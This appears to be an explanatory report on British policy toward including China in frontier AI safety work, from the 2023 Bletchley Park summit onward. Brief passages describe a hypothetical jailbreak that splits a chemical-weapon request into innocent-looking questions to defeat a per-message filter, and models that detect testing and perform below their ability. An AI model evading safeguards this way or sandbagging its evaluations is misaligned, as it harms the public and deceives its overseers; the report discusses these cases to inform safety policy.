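# The UK government's stance on including China in frontier AI safety efforts, from 2023

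## What including China can mean, and British policy before the invitation

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, invited China despite objections from within his party. China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, China signed a declaration on AI that Britain refused to sign.

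Britain, which had brought China in, ended up outside an agreement that China had joined. Whether that counts as a change of mind depends partly on what "including China" means, which can range from a seat at a conference to access to unpublished test results.

### Frontier AI and the work on its safety

Officials chose frontier AI as the subject for Bletchley (UK government, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose risks are the least well understood. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Models behind the frontier can still do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, trail the frontier by 3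 to 12 months. An ability that only a few companies' models have today may therefore be available to anyone, in any country, within about a year.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. This makes a chatbot less likely to produce something dangerous, but it also makes the chatbot better at following instructions and therefore a more useful product. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give this method as an example of safety research that also improves performance in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A government that shares alignment research with a rival may therefore also help that rival build more capable AI.

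Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or failures, before or after release. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers might give two groups the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, let only one group use the model, and measure how much further that group gets. Bengio and colleagues want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may respond by performing below its ability. In Britain, a government body called AISI is responsible for this testing. It opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

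### Five kinds of inclusion

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, governments state a common view and then act separately, as with a joint declaration. In collaboration, they do a piece of work together, such as a joint testing exercise by AISI and its American counterpart. Describing the British record requires a finer division, because China could have any one of the following without the others: a seat at a meeting, a signature, a place in a joint scientific review, technical exchange between testing bodies, and a channel for reporting incidents.

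Chinese delegates at a summit would learn what other governments fear and where those governments disagree. They would learn little of technical value, because ministers do not present test results at summits and the host can reserve part of the programme for allies. Britain would hear the Chinese position from Chinese officials and gain some standing as a country able to get Washington and Beijing into the same room. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before Bletchley, made this part of its case, arguing that Chinese attendance would help Britain assert a role in governing AI when several G7 leaders were apparently staying away.

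Negotiating a joint declaration with China would show each side which words the other will not accept, but China would otherwise learn nothing beyond what is in the published text. Britain would gain a statement it could later quote to Beijing, though this may be worth little because the text binds nobody. Bucknall and colleagues' example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent without starting any joint work. Every signatory also has to accept the wording, so Britain can end up not signing a declaration that China accepts.

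In a joint scientific review, experts from many countries survey the research on AI risk and agree on a summary. Most of the evidence is already public, so China would learn how other governments' experts interpret it and would get some say in the wording. Britain would get an account of the risks that Chinese experts had helped to check, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as a Western view. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain's technology department led in its early form. Bucknall and colleagues count 30 countries backing the interim version of May 2024, including the US and China, but warn that political pressure could skew such reviews towards national interests.

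Technical exchange between testing bodies would benefit both sides most, but Britain also has the most to lose from it. China would learn how British testers draw out dangerous abilities, which tests they trust and where particular models fail. Britain would learn about Chinese models and how carefully Chinese companies check them, which outsiders find hard to judge. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese labs acknowledge testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. The same paper cites a finding that risk evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have moved closer to American and British ones, so AISI would have at least one counterpart using methods it recognises. Some exchange would not involve sharing secrets. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and Bucknall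 and colleagues think that general frameworks of this sort probably expose nothing sensitive.

A channel for reporting incidents would let one government tell another that an AI system had caused serious harm, or nearly had. The two sides would first have to agree what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who hears which details. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases draw on news articles and so miss incidents that companies and governments keep quiet. China would learn of failures in British or American systems, perhaps before the weaknesses had been fixed. Britain would get early warning of failures that might cross borders, and a better chance of telling an accident from an attack. Bengio and colleagues list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their priorities. Such a channel does not require much trust. The Open Skies Treaty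 similarly let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew beforehand how much the others would see.

All five concern governments. Scientists have their own links, which are older and more extensive. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and has remained so since.

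### A safeguard that fails

Suppose AISI's testers find that a model refuses a direct request for help with a chemical weapon but complies when the user breaks the request into a dozen innocent-looking questions. Every developer with the same kind of safeguard would want to know. If a Chinese company learned of the flaw and fixed its own model, Britain would be safer too, because a criminal in Britain may be able to use a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

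But some of what the testers know is safer to pass on than the rest. The general finding, that splitting up a request defeats this kind of safeguard, is enough for developers to start looking for the flaw in their own systems. The exact questions would let them confirm it faster, but an attacker could also use those questions until the developers had fixed the flaw. To judge whether the answers were dangerous, the testers needed a marking key from people who understand chemical weapons, and that key is itself secret. The reason the safeguard failed may be commercially sensitive. Perhaps the developer had a second, smaller model read each message separately and never the whole conversation. A competitor would learn something from that about how the company builds its product, and the company may well have shown it to AISI in confidence.

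Bucknall and colleagues name four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about another strategic technology, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. In the chemical weapons case, the marking key would expose a secret of that kind and the account of the filter might help a rival catch up, while the finding alone does little of either.

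Once a developer has repaired a model that runs on its own servers, the exact questions lose most of their value to an attacker. They can remain useful against an open-weight model even after a repair, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Rival states have previously shared ways to make a dangerous technology safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

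Informed people differ, at least in emphasis, on how much of AI safety is like that. Bengio and colleagues, who come from Chinese, American and British institutions, hold that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Bucknall and colleagues assess each area separately. They judge that rivals can more easily work together on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check claims such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They judge shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, though they do not say that governments should avoid them. This is awkward for Britain because evaluation, AISI's main work, is what Britain has most of to offer and also what it would have to be most careful about sharing.

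### British policy on China by July 2023

As chancellor in the 2010s, George Osborne hailed a "golden era" of relations with China, but policy had moved far in the other direction by the time ministers considered AI. Chatham House's *Cleverly’s calculation makes ambivalence a clear policy* (2023) described the government's position in spring 2023 as a balance reached after years of such swings.

The fullest statement of that balance is the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), an update of its security and foreign policy published in March. Ministers called China under the Communist Party an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and set out a three-part policy: protect Britain, including its ability to gain an advantage from science and technology; align with allies and a broader group of partners; and engage with China directly, cooperating where possible on global problems.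 The government promised that national security would always come first when these aims conflicted. It also doubled its funding for expertise on China. The Cyprus Mail, in *Russia and China threaten to create global danger and disorder, Britain says* (2023), reported that the language was harder than in the 2021 version but that ministers still did not call China a threat, which was likely to disappoint many Conservatives.

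AI fell mostly on the guarded side of this policy. Ministers named climate and global health as the problems on which to cooperate with China. They treated AI as a field of competition between states, and planned to work on its rules through bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, neither of which includes China. In one passage, on defence, however, the UK government accepted that misunderstanding between major powers could lead to war, and undertook to work even with states that might threaten British interests so as to have "clear routes for de-escalation". That passage was not about AI, but the same reasoning would apply well to an AI incident channel.

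James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, defended the policy at Mansion House on 25 April. In *Our position on China* (2023), he refused to sum China up as a threat, a partner or an adversary, and argued that no significant global problem could be solved without it. His examples were climate change, pandemics, economic instability and nuclear proliferation. He did not mention AI, though the argument extends easily to it.

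Cleverly also gave an example of engagement that worked. In 2017 China's agriculture ministry acted on British research and restricted colistin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed, and sales fell by 90%. People hope that sharing AI safety findings will work in much the same way, with a foreign regulator acting on scientific evidence to everyone's benefit. But colistin was an easy case, because the advice gave away no weapons knowledge or trade secrets. In the same speech Cleverly promised not to stay silent about technology theft, and said that Britain expected China to keep the obligations it had freely entered into. A non-binding declaration on AI would give Britain a weaker basis for holding China to its commitments than a treaty would.

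On 13 July the Intelligence and Security Committee, the committee of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies, presented to Parliament a report on the threat from the Chinese authorities and Britain's response. Sunak (2023), in *Intelligence and Security Committee Report*, welcomed it the same day and called China more authoritarian at home and more assertive overseas. Parliament received this security case against China in the same summer that ministers were deciding whom to invite to Bletchley.

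### Who decides

The decision on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows how the British government settles conflicts between security and openness. In January 2020 ministers barred "high risk" suppliers from the core of the 5G network and capped their share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States imposed sanctions that cut Huawei off from products built on American semiconductor technology. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain and that nobody could continue to guarantee the security of its equipment. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, the National Security Council, chaired by the prime minister, decided on 14 July to ban new purchases from the end of that year and order operators to remove existing equipment by the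 end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, announced the decision to the Commons. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) records that officials sent binding directions to 35 operators.

Chatham House later attributed the ban to Huawei's close association with the Chinese state. The official reason was narrower, and the UK government insisted that it had not designed the policy around one company or country. Worry about the Chinese state may well explain why ministers first restricted Huawei, but they had been content with a cap until Washington acted. Even after the ban, people from both Huawei and AISI contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

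With AI, more offices are involved. No 10 can issue or withhold an invitation, while the Foreign Office manages relations with Beijing and considers how a refusal would affect British interests elsewhere. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology organised the Bletchley summit and houses AISI, so it employs the people who would do any joint testing. The security agencies advise on what an adversary could do with whatever Britain shares. Chatham House recalls that the heads of the British and American security services made an unprecedented joint appearance in 2022 to warn about China. The agencies' advice presumably carries less weight in deciding whether to invite China to a summit than in deciding whether to share test results or details of an incident. In the Huawei case, a technical judgement from the National Cyber Security Centre, following a decision in Washington, was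 enough to overturn a policy that ministers had announced six months earlier.

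## The decision to invite China, June to October 2023

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while visiting Washington for talks with President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said the summit would bring together "key countries", technology companies and researchers, but did not say whether those countries included China. Most of the announcement emphasised cooperation with allies. Sunak would stress in Washington the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" working on a shared framework, and the summit would build on talks at the G7 and the OECD.

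"Like-minded countries" is the British government's phrase for allies and other democracies with which it shares sensitive work. By September, reporters generally believed that Sunak had first meant the summit for these countries alone, though the wording of the announcement was a little less restrictive. In the same announcement, ministers said that the foreign secretary would convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI in July. China is a permanent member of the Council, so Britain already expected to discuss AI with it that summer, though not at a meeting where Britain chose the guests.

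### How the invitation came about

Calls to include China followed within weeks. On 18 July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported one made at a conference of the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank. By late August the government seems to have been persuaded. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing sources in the British and Japanese governments, reported that Britain was "keen to invite China" and that Japan had told Britain it would not support this. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed the story on 24 August in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). A few days later Cleverly became the first foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years.

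On the weekend of 9 and 10 September, the Sunday Times revealed that police had arrested two men in March under the Official Secrets Act. One was a researcher in Parliament whom police suspected of spying for China. The Independent reported that he had links to several senior Conservatives, including the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, and Alicia Kearns, who chaired the Commons foreign affairs committee. The researcher said he was completely innocent, and the prosecution later collapsed. China called the claim a "political farce", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams UK spying reports as political farce and malicious slander* (2023).

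Sunak was at the G20 summit in Delhi when the story broke, and raised it with Li Qiang, the Chinese premier. On 11 September he defended his approach in the Commons, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 11th September 2023* (2023). He said he had told Li that attempts to undermine British democracy were "completely unacceptable", and he reminded MPs that the government had blocked Chinese involvement in civil nuclear power, semiconductors and 5G. He said Britain still had to deal with China because of its Security Council seat, economy, carbon emissions and influence over Russia, but he did not include AI among these reasons.

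On 19 September Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China, saying that ministers could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". Journalists asked Sunak's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). Without saying that it did, he referred them to the Integrated Review Refresh, called China "an authoritarian country" and said it was right to engage only when this served the British public. In effect the government had dropped like-mindedness as a condition of entry, which was more honest than calling China like-minded.

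The same day, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, updated Parliament on the plans for Bletchley. His statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023), set out the summit's five objectives and did not mention China.

Britain still did not know whether China would send anyone. The Chinese embassy could not immediately tell Reuters whether China would attend, according to the Reuters report in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, and Downing Street would not say whether the invitation was addressed to President Xi Jinping. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reports that Oliver Dowden, by now deputy prime minister, confirmed Beijing's acceptance on the morning of 26 October, six days before the summit. He said the government expected China to attend but would wait and see.

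Later that morning, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, discussed the invitation as part of a longer argument about the dangers of frontier AI. "And yes – we've invited China," he said at the Royal Society, acknowledging that some people would have preferred to exclude it. Former prime minister Liz Truss then published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak did not withdraw it, but by the afternoon he was saying that he could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

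Events outside Britain contributed to his caution. In mid-October the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. A day later Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for cooperation between countries and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

### The government's argument

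Ministers argued, in nearly the same words, that China is a leading AI power, that the risks of frontier AI cross borders, and that a summit without China therefore could not contain them. When an MP asked what assessment the technology department had made of the invitation's effect on national security, the junior minister Paul Scully repeated Cleverly's sentence almost unchanged on 17 October. Scully (2023) added in *China* that the government had "determined that it is in our national interest" to invite Beijing. He did not describe a security assessment, though there may have been one he could not discuss.

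Whether China was a leading AI power in 2023 depends on the measure. In its June announcement, the government ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China, which was consistent with ministers treating China as a leading power. But the Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, and in the same announcement the government named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as the three most advanced frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and DeepMind is a London company owned by Google, so a summit without China could have included all three.

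That weakens the premise but does not refute it, because international agreements take years to negotiate, and Chinese developers might have reached the frontier of 2023 before governments had agreed what to do about it. China had also started regulating AI earlier. *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, credited China with a "first-mover advantage in generative AI", which let Chinese companies fit their models to the Communist Party's priorities from the start. Huw Roberts, an Oxford researcher who argued publicly for the invitation, wrote to the Financial Times that Chinese experience of AI regulation "would be invaluable" to the summit.

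Few people disputed that the risks cross borders. Roberts gave the clearest example in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Hüsch's collection of six experts' views for RUSI. If Western governments and companies agree on measures to stop advanced models from helping people obtain dangerous biological knowledge, but Chinese developers have no part in the agreement, someone who wants that knowledge can use a Chinese system. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a London firm that invests in AI companies, argued against inviting China partly because Chinese authorities had hidden the SARS outbreak of 2002 for four months. But SARS still spread abroad, which also shows that such risks cross borders. If anything, a state's concealment of accidents is a reason to want some contact with it about them.

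Cleverly's sentence shows that China has to be part of any lasting arrangement, but not that it had to be at the first meeting. Like-minded countries might have agreed on their own position first and then approached Beijing. In 2023, such an agreement would have covered the leading developers. Roberts went further than the evidence when he wrote that without China "any measures designed to strengthen AI safety will prove ineffective", since rules for the leading American and British companies would have had some effect, at least while those companies led.

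Some participants in a workshop held by GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, gave better reasons for acting early. They thought that the summit might be the only chance to draw China into such talks, and that Beijing would be more willing to follow a framework it had helped to write. Both claims are guesses about Chinese behaviour, though the second fits what usually happens in negotiations. Alex Petropoulos replied to the critics with *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, an article in the London business paper City A.M. He argued that there was barely any point in discussing rules on AI unless China agreed to them.

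Sunak set a lower standard, saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without "at least trying to engage" all the leading powers. This position is much easier to defend, because it would have held up even if China had declined to come or refused to sign anything. It also commits the government to very little, since Sunak could meet the standard by issuing an invitation, even if he then limited what the Chinese delegation could see.

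A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision".

### The critics' argument

Truss told Sunak she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quoted her objections at length. She said Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also argued that the government had been right to remove Huawei from the 5G network in 2020 and should have kept that decision in mind when choosing whom to invite. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". In HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*, Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, called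 China a threat and said that "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

The evidence for state control was strong. Air Street Press cited Chinese rules from 2022 on synthetic media, which required a "correct political direction", and newer rules under which AI-generated content had to reflect "Socialist Core Values". It also cited the use of AI in Xinjiang to repress the Uighurs. Ministers did not contest any of this, and Sunak's spokesman had called China authoritarian, but they disputed its relevance to this meeting. Scully described the summit's subject as safety risks from frontier AI, including "misuse leading to biological or cyber-attacks", and an authoritarian government also has reason to fear that one of its citizens could make a pathogen.

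In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, Camrose said that the world could not have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and another method for everyone else. But China already had its own method, in which regulators test chatbots for political obedience as well as safety. A British minister who wants one method for the whole world has to say which parts of China's method are about safety, and Camrose did not. This omission would have mattered more if the summit had tried to write general rules.

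Critics who doubted that China would keep its word could point to its record. Air Street Press wrote that China was still breaking commitments to open its markets that it had made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. It also accused China of instructing company delegates at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, to obstruct study groups until they accepted Chinese proposals. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post that November argued for including China, but conceded that the spying accusations had "done little to rebuild trust". An MI5 warning that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people had not helped either.

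Sunak, however, was not asking China to promise much. His stated aim for the summit was a first international statement "about the nature of these risks", so that governments could start from a shared understanding. Truss's objection would have been serious against a treaty limiting training or testing, but it had less force against a statement that gave China little to break. That also meant there was little to gain from China's signature, which was a reason not to accept much political damage to get it.

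The Huawei comparison is weaker because that ban concerned equipment inside British networks that security officials could no longer vouch for, and a delegation attending a summit would not install any equipment. Dowden, who had announced the Huawei ban, evidently saw no contradiction. He told the Financial Times in September that he was "totally clear about the national security implications of China", and in the same interview said he did not think there could be "meaningful multilateralism" without engaging with it.

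Duncan Smith had a point about the standing China might gain by attending. The day before the summit, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). It is harder to say how much this harmed Britain. Sunak also wanted the meeting to raise Britain's standing, and each government could present the same guest list as proof of its own importance.

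Camrose answered the concern about sharing information by saying that the summit was about safety and that Britain was "absolutely not talking about innovations within AI", which it "would not want to share with anybody but our allies". That answer was probably good enough for two days of ministerial discussion, but it is less convincing for the work the summit was supposed to start. The fourth of the five objectives Camrose himself had put before Parliament was to find areas for joint research on AI safety, including evaluating what models can do. Such research could give China some of the innovations that Camrose wanted to keep for allies. Information could also flow the other way. Cui Hongjian, of a research institute attached to the Chinese foreign ministry, told the Global Times in August that China's attendance would let Britain and others learn more about Chinese AI and how China regulates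 it.

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak also proposed a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to write a report on the state of AI science. The critics paid less attention to this proposal. The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate the panel's members, so an invitation to Bletchley was also likely to bring a place on the panel, whose work would continue after the summit. Chatham House noticed this and thought China's membership would set the panel apart from existing transatlantic and European projects.

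### Conservatives, Labour and the allies

Conservatives were divided over China, but seeing it as a threat did not always mean opposing its invitation. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee that summer, called China "the biggest geopolitical threat" of the century but still wanted it at the summit. He compared AI to nuclear power, where in his view regulation needed "total buy-in from the start". *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (Heren, 2023) reported that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, favoured a constructive relationship with Beijing and that the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, had warned against breaking ties. Some backbenchers, by contrast, wanted the government to label China a threat officially, as Truss had signalled she would when she was prime minister.

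Labour, then in opposition, said little about the invitation. Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, had supported inviting China before the government announced it. In UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023), he wrote that China "ought to be" there, while accepting that tension with the United States would keep military uses of AI off the agenda. Keir Starmer, the party leader, focused on the arrests. On 11 September he asked Sunak whether Cleverly had known about them before flying to Beijing, and how the government would deal with Chinese infiltration of British institutions. Sunak replied that Cleverly had raised interference on the trip, which did not fully answer the question. Starmer did not mention the summit. In PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*, the shadow technology minister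 Alex Davies-Jones complained that the government had told the opposition too little about its plans for the summit.

Japan's opposition is the best documented among allies. Nikkei had sources in both governments, and Roberts independently named Japan among the detractors. Japan objected to the timing. The G7 had agreed at Hiroshima in May to work out a common approach to generative AI, and Tokyo thought China should not join top-level talks until that work had produced something. It suggested holding separate meetings, one of them for G7 leaders only. Japan had a better argument than most of those heard in Westminster, because it accepted that China would have to be involved eventually and directly challenged the weak step in Cleverly's reasoning. Cui, who was not a neutral observer, suspected that Tokyo simply wanted to be Asia's only voice on AI.

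The US position is less certain. Air Street Press wrote in September that the United States and the EU had objected along with Japan, and a China Daily editorial of 17 September blamed American objections for the limits on China's role. Neither publication had first-hand knowledge of this, and China Daily is owned by the Chinese state. Whatever the Biden administration told the UK government in private, it did not make China's absence a condition of attending, and it sent Vice-President Kamala Harris to Bletchley even though it had been tightening chip controls on China in the weeks before the summit.

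### Inviting China to part of the summit

Britain could meet some of these objections without withdrawing the invitation by admitting China to only some sessions. Before Cleverly had confirmed anything, there were already reports that China would attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. The Guardian reported in September that the government might bar Chinese officials from half of the summit, a story the Global Times was still mentioning on 31 October. Ministers avoided confirming the report. Dowden told the Financial Times that they were "working through" the exact nature of China's participation, and Sunak's representatives were discussing the terms with Beijing.

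The summit's small size was one reason to divide its programme. Scully (2023), answering an MP who had asked whether the Chinese genetics company BGI was on the guest list, said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government would limit attendance to around 100 to keep the discussion small. In a group that size, participants would be aware of who was listening. In GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, the workshop's organisers reported fears that some topics "would not be as freely explored with Chinese representatives in the room", that disagreement would grow, and that other governments and companies might be less keen to take part. They thought side meetings among smaller groups would partly solve this.

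Closing some sessions to China also had a drawback, because Beijing could see from the programme that it was being excluded. The China Daily editorial called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should attend only to await the decisions of like-minded countries. Roberts, a more sympathetic critic, urged the organisers to remember how rare the opportunity was before they left China "largely sidelined". If the invitation was meant to give China a stake in the summit's outcome, each closed session undermined that aim.

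Chatham House took a position between Sunak and Truss. It listed reasons for suspicion, including a global wave of hacking through Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, which Britain and its allies had blamed on groups backed by the Chinese state. It accepted that the invitation might look contradictory from a government that talked about China in this way. But it wanted China involved, and advised ministers to "play the long game", win over sceptics at home and among allies, and stay cautious about the risks. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because the difficult decisions were about which sessions and documents China should see, and Chatham House did not say.

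Downing Street let each country choose its own delegates. The National (2023) reported on 31 October that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, was expected to lead a Chinese delegation with people from the foreign ministry, companies and universities.

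## China at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu spoke at the opening session on Wednesday 1 November, sharing a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had issued October's chip controls. Later that day China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. On Thursday Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, who agreed a plan for testing new AI models. China was not a party to that plan, and accounts conflict over whether Wu took part in any of Thursday's meetings.

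### The Chinese participants

On the eve of the summit, the UK government listed five Chinese participants: the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, attended, according to the organisation's *AI Safety in China #4*. Dao Insights' *China attends UK AI summit amid Tory furore and Musk welcome* reports that Britain also invited several scientists from leading Chinese universities.

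China had a small presence at the meeting of about 150 people. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and industry bodies on the attendee list, half of them with headquarters in the United States. Baidu was not on the list, although Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, called its chatbot, Ernie Bot, China's equivalent of ChatGPT. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Ernie Bot even with prompts in Chinese. No Chinese company attended Britain's meeting with most of the leading developers on Thursday.

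### Wednesday's sessions

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was due to open the summit and then hear from "nations at the frontier of AI development", according to the programme the UK government published in October. Wu spoke in this opening session. Delegates then split into eight roundtables that mixed ministers with executives and academics. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and AI's effects on society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

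Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises each roundtable but names only the chairs, so Zeng's is the only one that certainly included a Chinese participant. His group concluded that developers must test new frontier models "rigorously, in secure conditions", and that the promise of benefits did not justify rushing. It also warned that nobody can withdraw an open model after release.

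Wu had expressed a different view on open models that morning, calling for countries to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms", in the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, pointed out to Henshall that China benefits from open release, which some in the West were starting to abandon for fear of misuse. The difference shows that Chinese participants at Bletchley were not simply there to repeat one position, although Zeng himself may not have disagreed with his government, since officials were summarising a group discussion.

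Nothing in the published conclusions would have helped a rival build a better model. For instance, participants in the roundtable on misuse agreed that GPT-4 and similar systems made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. The summary does not specify which tasks became easier or how anyone had measured the difference. Participants may have said more during the discussion, but they had reason not to reveal secrets in front of competing companies, whether or not China was there.

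### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Much of Wu's speech came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative's text to the secretary-general with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

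Chinese and British officials had a good deal in common on safety. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It also called for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observed that this language mirrored British and American proposals. Concordia AI thought the reference to terrorism might mean that China was interested in sharing information about such misuse.

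The rest of the Initiative was largely about access to AI. Beijing said that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies", a complaint that plainly covered the American chip controls. When Wu told the summit that all nations had the right to develop AI, Drexel thought he was alluding to those controls.

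Chinese officials later linked access to safety more explicitly. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* describes a briefing at which an official from China's internet regulator attacked the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain and said that "common development" of AI was a prerequisite for its "common governance". If Beijing meant this literally, Britain had little to bargain with, because only Washington could lift the American controls.

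Britain had a choice about exclusive groups and about where to hold the talks. China wanted any new international institution for AI to come out of discussions at the UN, with more say for developing countries. The British government chose the guests at Bletchley, but Chinese delegates still promoted their country's Global AI Governance Initiative there and planned bilateral talks with other countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the Initiative alongside proposals from South Korea and the African Union, without endorsing it.

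### What the Declaration committed China to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and familiar concerns such as bias, privacy and human rights. It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories saw risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

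That last phrase was the most important one for China to accept, because its own Initiative two weeks earlier had mentioned "unpredictable risks" and human control but not catastrophe. Britain could now cite China's agreement to the stronger word in its dealings with Beijing.

The Declaration's wording on cooperation is warm but not very firm. It describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", so the signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier AI, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the Declaration, and each time they leave the decision to individual governments.

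The clause on national differences was probably the most useful to Beijing. Under it, countries would build their own policies on AI risk, recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could therefore go on testing chatbots for political obedience and say that it was following the Declaration. Other governments needed the clause too, because the EU was negotiating a detailed AI law, the United States relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies, and Britain was in no hurry to legislate. Some of Britain's allies, as well as China, would not have signed a text that required a single approach.

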